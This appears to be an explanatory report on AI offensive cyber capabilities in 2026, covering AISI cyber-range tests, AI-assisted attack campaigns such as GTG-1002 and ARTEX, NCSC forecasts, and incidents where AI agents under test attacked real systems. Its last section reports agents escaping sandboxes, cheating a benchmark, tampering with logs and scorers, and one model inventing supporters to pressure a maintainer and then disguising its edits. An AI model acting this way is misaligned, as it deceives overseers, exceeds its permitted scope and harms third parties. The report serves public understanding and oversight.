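Small differences in doubling time soon produce large differences in task length. Over two years, the November estimate implies tasks 8 times as long and the February estimate tasks about 34 times as long. The minister Liz Kendall was therefore a little careless with the figures in an open letter to business leaders on 15 April 2026. She cited an AISI finding that Computer Weekly's *UK businesses must face up to AI threat, says government* reports as frontier capabilities doubling every four months. That would mean growth of 8 times a year, against 5.9 for AISI's February estimate. The four-month figure may reflect the newest models, but a month later AISI still considered it unclear whether those models had started a faster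 trend. The estimates also measure the length of tasks, and a model that can do tasks twice as long isn't necessarily twice as dangerous.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 far exceeded the February trend. At that pace, the 80% horizon would grow from Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes to roughly 45 minutes by April 2026. The suite has six tasks that take experts eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five on every attempt.

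These results also show that the method stops working when models rarely fail, because it relies on fitting a curve to how success falls as tasks get longer. The best models hardly failed even on the longest task, which takes an expert 12 hours. AISI could still calculate a horizon only because it limited every attempt to 2.5 million tokens and used simple software around the model. AISI says that without the token limit, success rates are so high that the calculation becomes impossible. The published horizons are therefore useful for comparing models under the same restriction, but they understate what the models can do.

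The estimates also call for caution because the upper end of the scale depends on those six long tasks, for which AISI has few human timings. In addition, AI systems can easily do some jobs that take people a long time, but get stuck on others that people finish quickly. Leaving out any single model did not change the February estimate much, which gives some support for the direction and rough speed of the trend up to that month. For models released since then, the suite can provide little more than a lower limit.

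### The Last Ones

AISI built The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network, to test whether a model can carry an intrusion through all its stages. The attack has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. The model starts with access to the network, so it doesn't have to break in.

In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps, doing so in 3 of its 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, and Claude Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16. The average is useful for comparing models that never finish. A newer version of Mythos Preview later finished in 6 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 finished in 2 of 10 attempts according to Digital Watch, or 3 of 10 according to a later AISI post.

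With 32 steps in a row, small improvements in reliability greatly increase the chance of finishing. If every step were equally hard and a model had to get all of them right, a 30% chance of finishing would require about 96.3% reliability on each step, and a 60% chance would require about 98.4%. The calculation is rough because real steps vary in difficulty and a model can often retry one. But it helps explain how models can go from never finishing to finishing often within months.

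Models also get further in an attack when they can use more computing. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on The Last Ones and on a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Progress rose log-linearly with the computing a model could use, so going from 10 to 100 million tokens added about as many steps as going from 1 to 10 million. AISI saw no point at which the gains stopped. Each further step costs more than the last, but a well-funded attacker can pay for it.

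Results from only ten attempts are less precise than they look. The usual measure of this uncertainty is a 95% confidence interval, the range of true success rates reasonably consistent with the results. For 3 successes in 10, the interval is about 7% to 65%. A model with a true rate of 7% would have only about a 3% chance of succeeding three or more times, and a model with a true rate of 65% would have a similar chance of succeeding three times or fewer. For 6 successes in 10, the interval is about 26% to 88%.

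The two intervals overlap a lot. If the older and newer versions of Mythos Preview were equally good and completed nine of 20 attempts between them, a gap of three or more completions would appear about 37% of the time, so the scores on The Last Ones don't establish that the newer version was better. The industrial range, Cooling Tower, provides stronger evidence. The older version got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network and could not complete the range, while the newer version completed it in 3 of 10 attempts.

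Even the bottom of the interval, a 7% success rate, is worrying for a defender, because an attacker who can try ten times at that rate has about an even chance of getting through at least once. This assumes that failed attempts go unnoticed. AISI points out that The Last Ones range had no active defenders or defensive tools, and that it did not penalize the model for setting off alarms. AISI therefore couldn't say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against well-defended networks.

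### Zero Energy

AISI responded with a harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. It published the results on 1 December 2026 in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*. AISI describes the network as "threat-modelled", meaning that its designers chose its protections based on how an attacker might proceed.

The largest change from The Last Ones is that AISI planted no route to the goal. In most hacking tests, the designers leave a series of weaknesses for the attacker. AISI and the American security company SpecterOps instead tried to build a secure network, and the NCSC helped to review it. The review found no complete path to the target, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* reports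 that the network had separate corporate, management and research sections, encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated workstation for administrators and automated protection on its machines.

The models received a connection to the network but no login details or hints. Their one objective was to obtain the credential for the administrator account in the research section. AISI blocked internet access, a sensible precaution after agents in other tests had reached real organisations' systems.

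GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released in September, succeeded in all 11 attempts that ran to completion, and that an unrelated infrastructure problem cut a twelfth short. GPT-5.6 Sol, from July, never succeeded.

GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. These costs are for tokens at OpenAI's public prices. A criminal would also have to obtain a model without its safeguards, which may cost more than the tokens.

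Diario TI adds that AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, before its release. Twelve runs of that length don't fit into four days one after another, so AISI must have run several at once. An attacker could likewise use the model against several companies at once.

A model that succeeds in all 12 attempts may still fail sometimes. If its true success rate were 78%, it would have about a 5% chance of succeeding 12 times in a row (0.78^12), so the result supports a true rate above about 78%, at one-sided 95% confidence. For GPT-6 Astra's 11 successes, the lower limit is about 76%, or 66% if the interrupted run counts as a failure.

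Luck is unlikely to explain the gap with GPT-5.6 Sol. If Sol had made only three attempts, and two equally good models had 12 successes in 15 runs between them, one would succeed every time and the other fail every time by chance about once in 455 times. When nobody has planted a route, a model may fail because it isn't good enough or because no route exists. The Astra models' success rules out the second explanation for Sol's failures.

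However, these percentages describe repeated tests on the same network. Every run faced the same machines with the same faults, so the 12 runs are weak evidence of how often the model would succeed on other networks. AISI did not pick Zero Energy at random, but even if it had picked a company network at random and the model had broken into it every time, the same calculation, with one success in one network, would support only the conclusion that the model could break into more than 5% of such networks.

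### The conditions of the test

AISI disabled the models' cyber safeguards, as government testers often do, so the result does not describe the public versions. The network's automated protection could block some actions, but no security team watched for alarms, and no person or AI system responded to them. A company's security team would have time during a 15-hour run to notice the attack and disconnect a machine. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, cautioned that the result was not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

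Irregular, a private testing company, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model averaged 100% on short tasks in finding and exploiting flaws, compared with 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On tasks in evading detection, GPT-6 Astra averaged 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol 51%. If those tasks are a fair sample, the skill GPT-6 Astra used to get through Zero Energy improved much faster than the skill it would need against a watchful defender. Irregular also found no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

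Some ordinary protections were also missing. AISI turned off several Windows security features, including Credential Guard, which isolates stored login secrets, because they did not work well on simulated machines running inside other simulated machines. Turning them off may have made the test easier, since its goal was to obtain a credential. The software also lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.

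The models had another advantage because a misconfiguration let them reach internal systems from the start, although they still had no login details. AISI had meant them to get through the network's outer machines first. In its words, quoted by Mathur, the models started from "a position of assumed compromise". Security teams often run tests that begin this way, on the reasonable assumption that somebody will eventually get in. But Zero Energy, like The Last Ones, therefore tested what a model does after it has a foothold, not whether it could gain one from outside.

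The mistake also weakens the description of the network as hardened, because the review had missed it. But real companies often make such mistakes, so a network with one unnoticed error may be a fairer test than a perfect one. In the next version, AISI plans to strengthen the separation between the parts of the network and to start some runs outside the network and others inside, which will allow a direct comparison.

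Finally, the network was small and ran entirely on the company's own premises. Help Net Security notes that most organisations use cloud services to check who is logging in, and Zero Energy had none. It also had no real users or forgotten old machines. A larger network could be harder to attack because there is more to search and more ways to get lost, or easier because it has careless staff and old software. Haigh thought Zero Energy might be more secure than many real company networks. He also considered it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some share of British organisations by themselves. The test alone could not support that judgement, which rests partly on what the NCSC sees when it deals with real incidents.

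### Why AISI calls the result a floor

Despite these limits, *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (The Jakarta Post, 2026) reports that AISI described its findings as "a floor, not a ceiling". One of AISI's reasons is that better software around the model, a larger budget or a person steering it could improve the results. The earlier experiments with token budgets support this, at least for tasks that a model does not yet complete reliably. A model that already succeeds every time can't raise its score on Zero Energy, so any hidden ability would have to show up in faster and cheaper runs or in success on harder networks.

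AISI's other reason is that the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools, which it had not seen models do in its earlier ranges. It took this as a sign that their abilities probably go beyond what it measured. This expert judgement is plausible, since a model that can do original research on one network can presumably do some on another, but AISI did not test how far the behaviour carries over.

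The results are a floor for what these models can do without safeguards against an undefended network of this kind. The models might achieve less against a real company, because the missing defenders, the disabled protections and the head start all made the attack easier. AISI also did not measure how much the models help human attackers.

### Tests that saturate

A test is saturated when the best models get nearly everything right, and AISI's tests now reach that point very quickly. Before April 2026, no publicly released model had completed The Last Ones. By September, OpenAI had released a model that could complete the much harder Zero Energy every time. AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, told *The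 Guardian*, as quoted by Engadget. AISI had raised its forecasts throughout the year, but progress was still faster than it predicted, according to cursdeguvernare.ro's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”*.

The problem extends beyond AISI. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 100% on ExploitBench, a cyber benchmark, and the model also averaged 100% on two of Irregular's groups of short tasks.

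A saturated test can still show that a model is dangerous, but it no longer shows how quickly models are improving. A model that succeeds in 12 of 12 runs could have a true success rate of 90% or 99.9%. A test that every model fails also hides improvement. Zero Energy went from unsolved to saturated between a July model and a September model, with no partial success in between to serve as a warning. Time and cost can still distinguish models for a while. Both Astra models succeeded in every completed run, but the newer one came out about ten weeks later, and its median run took a little over a third as long and cost about 40% as much.

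Building harder tests faster would help, but Zero Energy took five months to build, and at AISI's February rate the length of task that models can handle doubles in about that time. A designer who aims slightly above the best current model will probably finish too late. If the designer aims much higher, every model may fail for a year and the testers would learn nothing.

AISI has said it plans to add defenders to its tests. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, a study from the research organisation RAND, also conclude that tests now need defenders, because models have outgrown the simpler settings. They warn that such tests are much more complex and expensive to build, and that the results depend on how skilled the defenders are. Using the same team against every model would make the scores easier to compare, but the defenders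 would learn from each attack, so later models would face a more skilled team.

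## What have attackers done with AI so far?

After a cyber attack, the victim can examine network traffic, login records and altered machines, but these rarely show whether a person or a model chose the commands. Better evidence comes from people who can read the attacker's instructions to the model, such as those who work for the AI company that hosts it, find the server the attacker used, or run a decoy system that the attacker entered. Such evidence exists for an espionage campaign in 2025 and several campaigns in autumn 2026. Governments have said much less about how they recognised AI in the October and November 2026 attacks on their own systems.

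### The GTG-1002 campaign

Anthropic hosted the model used in the September 2025 espionage campaign, so it could read the attackers' prompts. In its November 2025 report, it called the group GTG-1002 and said the attackers had used Claude Code, its coding agent. They targeted technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. They got past the model's safeguards by claiming the work was legitimate security testing.

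Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90% of the work. *The Dawn of the Autonomous Agent*, a post by the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, lists exploiting flaws, moving between machines and analysing intelligence among the model's tasks. Anthropic gave little detail on how it arrived at the percentage. If it counted commands, a high share is not surprising, because most commands in an intrusion are routine. People stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign, such as whether to go from exploring a network to attacking it, and these decisions may have mattered more than their number suggests.

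The model also made mistakes. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as secret discoveries, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic called these mistakes an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Only a handful of the roughly thirty attempts succeeded.

Several security researchers found the published evidence weak. Kevin Beaumont complained that Anthropic's report contained no indicators of compromise, the technical traces (such as internet addresses) that let other organisations check their own records for the same attacker. He added that the attackers used off-the-shelf techniques that defenders could already detect. Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, doubted that attackers could get so much more out of the model than everyone else could. Anthropic's announcement also first claimed thousands of requests per second, which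 the company later corrected to thousands of requests, often several per second.

Without those technical traces, outsiders have to take Anthropic's word for most of the story. The company had mixed motives, since the report showed its product helping spies but also advertised how capable the product was. Still, Anthropic was in a good position to know that a model had done the work. Tentler's doubt also looks weaker now, because models had completed AISI's 32-step simulated intrusion by April 2026, and attackers have used agents in many real campaigns since August. This evidence doesn't confirm the 80 to 90% figure, however.

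### ARTEX

In July 2026 a developer using the name Autumn-27 released ARTEX on the code-sharing site GitHub. ARTEX does not include an AI model, so each user connects an outside one.

Attackers have used ARTEX since at least August, according to the FBI's 13 November advisory, *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026). They targeted finance, government, technology, defence, semiconductors, energy, healthcare, manufacturing, telecommunications and law. IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* (2026) points out that the advisory does not name any hospital or government department as a confirmed victim.

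ARTEX's developer took the code down on 8 October, after reports of abuse. He is a Chinese cybersecurity engineer and denies responsibility for crimes committed with the tool, according to Greig (2026), in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'*. By then others had made copies and variants, and there is also a commercial edition, ARTEX PRO. In early November researchers found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed to the internet. The security firm Infrawatch counted 8,105 machines running ARTEX or similar frameworks, Infosecurity Magazine reported. Some of these installations presumably belong to legitimate testers, so the counts don't show how many attackers use the tools.

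The evidence that attackers used AI is fairly good here, because researchers have examined ARTEX installations that attackers controlled. The FBI reports that these mostly ran Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's Flash family, which are cheap, capable and had no visible safeguards against this kind of work.

The advisory's best-known claim is that some intrusions went from initial targeting to privileged access in under three hours. Kiến Thức's *FBI cảnh báo tin tặc dùng AI tự động hóa tấn công* (2026), a Vietnamese news report, attributes this figure to Microsoft data that the FBI cited. Canadian officials later gave the same figure for attackers' access to cloud systems, so the two agencies may be repeating one company's observation. The advisory doesn't include the number of intrusions that were this fast or how long the others took.

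### How often the attacks succeeded

iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* (2026) collects figures for four ARTEX campaigns, which come mostly from security companies and the police.

| Campaign | Who described it | Targets | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korean banks | FBI and CrowdStrike | Shinhan, KB Kookmin and Hana | Personal data of about 67,000 people exposed |
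| South Korean gang | Police | More than 90 organisations | About 8.2 million records stolen, seven suspects arrested |
| Customers of ConnectWise Cloud Backup | Microsoft and Huntress | More than 2,250 customer environments | At least 162 compromised |
| Vapor Panda, which CrowdStrike calls a Chinese espionage group | CrowdStrike | More than 200 organisations in 14 countries | At least nine compromised |

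The gang's case may eventually produce the best public evidence, because police can often seize suspects' computers when they arrest them, and a trial would test the claims. For now, iAfrica says the gang "mostly" used ARTEX, so some of the 8.2 million records may be unconnected to ARTEX.

In the bank case, the security company CrowdStrike saw the attacker's prompts, which is direct evidence of AI use. The attacker combined ARTEX with Claude Code. *FBI warns cybercriminals are using AI to hack companies* (Phillips, 2026) reports that CrowdStrike concluded with "moderate confidence" that the attacker was probably a Chinese speaker who wanted money, because the prompts were in Chinese and ARTEX comes from China. The language of the prompts is some evidence about the attacker, but the tool's origin is much weaker evidence because anyone could download it.

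There are two versions of the FBI's advisory on the ConnectWise case. In the copy on its crime-reporting website, the FBI wrote that the attack "enabled access" to more than 2,250 customer environments. Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026), which reprinted the advisory on 19 November, has "attempted sign-ins" instead. The second version is probably a correction, since it agrees with IBTimes UK's account and fits better with the 162 compromises that the security company Huntress found. If Huntress found every compromise, about 7% of the attempts succeeded, but it may have missed some, so the true share could be higher.

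The reports disagree more widely about Vapor Panda. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026), also citing CrowdStrike, reports that the group breached about 140 targets in 11 days. That would be 70% of the 200 targets, while the other report's minimum of nine successes would be under 5%. The higher number may be a count of organisations attacked rather than breached. The lower number is somewhat more believable because most attempts in the ConnectWise campaign apparently failed, but the two reports aren't enough to settle the matter.

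Counting successes is also difficult because agents' own records are unreliable. Amazon's decoy systems, which attackers mistake for real ones, captured records from agents at work between 3 October and 5 November. In the largest campaign, attackers stole keys for commercial AI services and used them to pay for the search for more keys. In another, attackers targeted cryptocurrency exchanges and used live deepfakes to get past identity checks. However, IBTimes UK notes that Amazon could not verify the successes agents recorded on systems it did not monitor. Given the false claims in the GTG-1002 campaign, an agent's report that it has captured an account shouldn't count as a breach until somebody has checked with the account's owner.

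IBTimes UK reports that Amazon also had only moderate confidence that ARTEX was involved. The Vanguard USA reports that Amazon had moderate confidence in a link to several groups connected with China.

Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026) reports that the FBI considers ARTEX particularly good at finding neglected systems, such as supplier portals, old services and the servers behind phone apps. A large organisation may have hundreds of these, and a skilled person would soon tire of checking them all. Even if the framework sets off alarms, the attack can be over before the defenders agree on a response.

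### The FBI's Countershift campaign

On 30 November the FBI launched Countershift, a 90-day effort to help organisations prepare for AI-driven cyber-attacks. It runs until early March 2027, and all 55 FBI field offices will work with large companies, local businesses, police departments and county governments, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Launches Countershift to Combat AI-Driven Cyber-Attacks* (2026).

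MeriTalk's *FBI Launches 90-Day Countershift Cyber Defense Campaign* describes advice on controlling the passwords and keys that software uses, checking updates before installing them, verifying the identity of job applicants and suppliers, limiting an organisation's own AI tools, and keeping essential services going during an attack. Most of this advice would have been sensible before AI. The advice most specific to fast, automated attacks is to decide in advance who can act in an emergency and how to cut off a compromised account. If an attacker needs less than three hours, a company has little time to find a manager with the authority to shut down a system.

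Countershift offers companies guidance and closer contact with the FBI, but they can ignore it. The White House has been stricter with federal agencies. According to the Egyptian news report *FBI يطلق برنامجاً لمواجهة الهجمات السيبرانية المدعومة بالذكاء الاصطناعي* (El Balad, 2026), it announced on 25 November that agencies must fix high-risk software flaws within three days and that CISA would get more than 200 extra staff, with over 400 more planned. The three-day rule should help against attackers who exploit known flaws, but it doesn't address default passwords.

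### The attacks on three governments

The European Commission has linked an October attack on its systems to AI tools. But the claim that the tool was ARTEX comes from press reports, and Martin repeats it with the word "reportedly". A victim can check such a claim by comparing its own records with the technical traces of ARTEX in the FBI's advisory. A match would be much better evidence that ARTEX was used than the speed of the attack, though it would not identify the attacker.

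In Britain, the attack on the **Department for Work and Pensions** came to light on Thursday 26 November. The department pays the state pension and most benefits for people of working age. It took its online services down as a precaution, and they were still down on 1 December, although payments continued. Some of the affected systems held personal data, but the department said there was so far "no evidence of customer data loss". The attackers may still have taken data, since the investigation was only a few days old.

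Ministers were inconsistent about how sure they were that AI was involved. On 30 November, Prime Minister Burnham told the parliamentary committee that the speed and nature of the activity "does indicate" the use of AI, then said in the same answer that the government was "confirming" that AI had enabled the attack. Downing Street said that day only that the attack's speed and nature "suggested" it. Pat McFadden, the minister in charge of the department, told the House of Commons that his department believed AI tools had enabled the attack. Martin notes that the government has named neither a suspect nor the agency that made the assessment.

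Downing Street's wording fits the published evidence best. Speed alone is a weak sign of AI because attackers have long used ordinary scripts to try thousands of passwords. Speed is stronger evidence if attackers without AI are rarely as fast. Suppose, with invented figures, that AI plays a part in half of all serious intrusions and that 80% of those are unusually fast. If 40% of the other intrusions are equally fast, an unusually fast intrusion has a 67% chance of involving AI. If only 10% of the others are that fast, the chance rises to 89%. British agencies may have the data for this kind of comparison, but the government has not published it.

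The "nature" of the attack could be stronger evidence of AI use. Unlike a script, which repeats what its author wrote, an AI agent can read an unexpected error message and try something suitable seconds later. Records of many such adjustments, each faster than a person could type, would be hard to explain without a model. Burnham didn't say whether investigators had found such records. He ordered an urgent investigation and a review of every department's cyber defences.

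**Canada** disclosed its attacks on 30 November, the day Burnham spoke to the committee. According to the Daily Sabah, the office of the government's chief information officer said it had detected unauthorised activity on government networks in recent weeks, apparently by attackers using AI-powered tools. The office warned that some public websites and services might go offline as a precaution, and promised to inform anyone whose data was affected. The foreign minister, Anita Anand, wrote on X that the attackers had also targeted the government's trade permit portal. Canadian officials were more cautious than Burnham about saying the attackers had used AI, but they did not publish their evidence either.

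Several services failed in the week around the FBI's advisory, but *What is ARTEX?* (Stanton, 2026) points out that officials have not linked any of these outages to ARTEX or to AI. Microsoft 365 went down, the Federal Aviation Administration stopped flights across the US for hours, and customers had trouble with several large banks.

### More attacks on old weaknesses

The NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), a blog post of 24 November, reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. According to Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro* (2026), the attackers automatically searched for systems exposed to the internet and tried to exploit them, and in some cases they made services unavailable or broke into systems. None of the weaknesses they targeted was new. The NCSC's annual review, published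 on 3 November, had already concluded that AI had not produced a new class of attack in any of the real attacks it had seen, according to techUK's *AI didn’t create the weaknesses, it’s revealed them* (2026).

Martin lists the advantages the NCSC saw in the frameworks: they work faster than people, search exhaustively, learn from failures at once and cost little to run at scale. Many organisations were safe mainly because nobody had the time to attack them. A forgotten key on an obscure server might have gone unnoticed for years, since finding it would have taken a skilled person more time than it was worth. The NCSC says an agent can find one in minutes. The technique is the same as before, but many more organisations are now worth attacking. Existing defences still work against it, and the NCSC says ordinary good practice can prevent "nearly everything" it has seen.

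Martin reports no figure for the rise, so its size is hard to judge. The NCSC's annual totals don't help much either, because the agency may have changed its definition or its way of counting. It counted 80 nationally significant incidents in the year to August 2026, about 60% fewer than the 204 of the year before, according to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology research office. But The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026) reports that the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, told its CYBERUK conference in 2026 that the agency was handling four nationally significant incidents a week, and that the rate had been fairly steady since the previous October. At that rate, the total would reach 80 in 20 weeks, so the apparent fall isn't reassuring. The reporting year also ended on 31 August, when attackers were only beginning to use ARTEX.

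The Reuters survey that found 30% to 100% more breaches covers the right period, but it included only 16 technology, cybersecurity and insurance companies. El Balad reports that "several" of them gave increases in that range for October. The others may have seen smaller increases or none. Some of the companies also sell protection against breaches, so figures from sources that don't are needed too.

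### How the NCSC's forecasts turned out

The NCSC's January 2024 forecast covered the following two years, and its May 2025 forecast runs to 2027. In both, the agency expected AI to improve existing techniques rather than create new ones, and it has since observed this. This was their most important correct prediction, although the NCSC is partly assessing its own forecasts.

The 2024 forecast was less accurate about who would be able to use AI for more advanced work. The NCSC expected this work to require expertise, money and good training data, because attackers would need to train their own models, though it saw a "realistic possibility" that these barriers would shrink as better models spread. In the campaigns described above, attackers mostly used models that other people had trained. By May 2025 the NCSC had corrected its forecast, and thought it almost certain that most groups would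 use or adapt commercial and open-source models.

In its 2024 forecast, the NCSC also expected AI to give even the most capable states minimal uplift in lateral movement. According to Anthropic, GTG-1002 used a model for this work in September 2025, four months before the forecast period ended. A state-backed group could presumably have moved through those networks without AI, so the model may only have saved staff time. Even so, "minimal" now looks too low. The NCSC expected no uplift for novices at this stage of an attack, and that held up until the ARTEX campaigns began, about seven months after the forecast period ended.

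In May 2025 the NCSC predicted that skilled criminals would bypass the safeguards on AI models and commercial penetration-testing tools, and sell the results as a service to less skilled criminals. It was right that testing tools would cause trouble, but the tool that spread fastest was free. Its developer had published it for legitimate testing, so criminals didn't need to buy it.

The same assessment emphasized AI help with finding and exploiting software flaws. The autumn attacks don't yet support that emphasis, since most of them didn't need such help. The forecast period isn't over, though, and the hacking tests of 2026 suggest that the models can do this work. Attackers may not have bothered with new flaws while easier ways in still worked.

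In 2025, the NCSC judged fully automated, advanced attacks "unlikely" before 2027. In British intelligence assessments, "unlikely" means a probability of roughly 25% to 35%, so such an attack before 2027 would not show that the forecast was unreasonable. Nor did the NCSC mean that there was no need to plan for one.

*Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that the NCSC now thinks attackers will likely use AI by 2028 to exploit, on a large scale, known flaws in old technology across critical infrastructure. States are the main concern, and Russian hackers have already adapted open-source models to their intelligence needs, according to ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*.

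techUK's *NCSC Annual Review* adds two more predictions. One is that states will be able to use AI in their cyber operations by 2028, which must mean something more advanced than what Anthropic described in 2025, or it has already come true. The other is that attackers will likely use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on British critical infrastructure. "Likely" means about 55% to 75% on the same scale, and a single well-documented case would be enough to confirm it.

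## What happened when AI agents under test attacked real systems?

Several times in 2026, AI agents under test attacked the systems of real organisations without being told to. Most of the agents were doing hacking exercises and looked for the solution on computers unrelated to the exercise. The best-documented cases involve models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Models from Meta and Google reportedly did similar things during tests by an outside partner.

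### Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking problems, and had tried to isolate them from the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents exploited flaws in their shared infrastructure and got online. They then compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An unreleased research model, similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol and running with reduced safeguards, did most of this.

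Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents had done. METR published their findings as *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), and Greenblatt (2026), the investigator from Redwood, summarises them. About 1,200 agents, each in its own sandbox (an isolated test environment), had been using an unapproved message board. Within four hours they had developed a cheat that worked across ExploitGym. They spent the next few days trying to make the scoring software accept it, and also tried to tamper with logs. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports totals of more than 70,000 messages and 700 agents that took part in the attack. At least one agent judged the activity malicious and stayed out of it.

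Accounts differ on what the agents were trying to do. Fortune (2026) reported in July, drawing on Hugging Face's investigation, that they were searching the company's datasets for answers to the test. The METR and Redwood team concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. That team could read the agents' messages and reasoning, so its account is probably better, but according to noze, 7% of the transcripts it examined were spoofed, so even these records need checking. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face said the agent "wasn't trying to break things", although it had entered a company's systems without permission.

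OpenAI was slow to realise that it was responsible for the Hugging Face breach. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, it found out when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed several warning signs in the preceding weeks and that its agents had also entered other outside systems. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI traced the behaviour back to May. In a separate case earlier in the year, a group of OpenAI's agents hijacked a German wiki, which OpenAI confirmed only after Reuters had reported it (Nolan, 2026).

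The outside investigation by METR and Redwood can't explain how the behaviour began. Fortune reported in August that OpenAI had asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. By that week, the agents had already been misbehaving for about two months.

### Anthropic's four incidents

Anthropic then scanned about 141,000 transcripts of its own cyber evaluations and, on 30 July, disclosed that it had found three break-ins. In August it found a fourth, from January, in transcripts that the scan had missed. In its later assessment of the incidents, Anthropic reports that a wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

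All four incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises that the same outside partner had built. The instructions described a fictional scenario and did not specify which systems the model could attack. They also told the model that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours.

| Model | What it did | How it interpreted the situation |
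|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, then used leaked credentials to enter a security company's database | Repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with a name like the fictional target's, copied user data in bulk and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real, but assumed it was part of the exercise |
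| Internal research model | Broke into the accounts of unrelated third parties | Took the internet for a replica, and stopped when it realised its mistake |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into third parties' systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic has made only a preliminary assessment |

Anthropic has notified the affected organisations. Less reassuringly, it had to find these cases by reading old transcripts, and it took about seven months to find the earliest one.

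OpenAI's models did something similar in tests by Irregular. Willison quotes OpenAI's explanation that a misconfigured test gave the models access to the public internet, where a real website had the same name as the fictional target. One of the models exploited the real website.

### AISI's July tests and its new controls

Between 25 and 28 July, AISI ran seven models, 122 times in total, to compare a new cyber range with an existing one. It asked the agents to solve a security challenge inside the range. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. It had also switched off the developers' cyber filters.

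In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions on the live internet that went beyond the test. Mythos 5 took 17 of these, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35 runs. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people will later install. It proposed a malicious change to a public open-source project, invented several people to support the change and pressed a maintainer to approve it. When somebody challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer still refused the change.

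One agent also posted public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. The runs were therefore not independent, so 10 in 122 is a poor estimate of how often an agent would start behaving like this by itself.

AISI found no real-world harm, although some actions had limited effects. This was partly because of luck in whom its agents approached. One member of the public suspected that some code was malicious and opened it only in a secure environment. During general monitoring on the morning of 28 July, AISI's security staff noticed data leaving through a network that hides the origin of traffic, and they stopped every run within an hour. Nobody had been watching the evaluation itself for the previous three days.

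The set-up had mistakes. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task without exceeding the permitted scope. In others, the agent had everything it needed and misbehaved anyway. According to OpenAI's own account, the instructions identified the simulated networks to attack and listed some systems as out of bounds, but did not explain what the agents could do on the internet.

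AISI stopped the related evaluations and disabled internal access to the most capable models. In August it promised the following changes:

- Its cyber ranges would get the detailed network controls that it already used in other evaluations, and staff would have to justify any internet access.
- New monitoring would follow each test as it ran and be able to block an action.
- Staff would check that agents could solve each task by the intended route.

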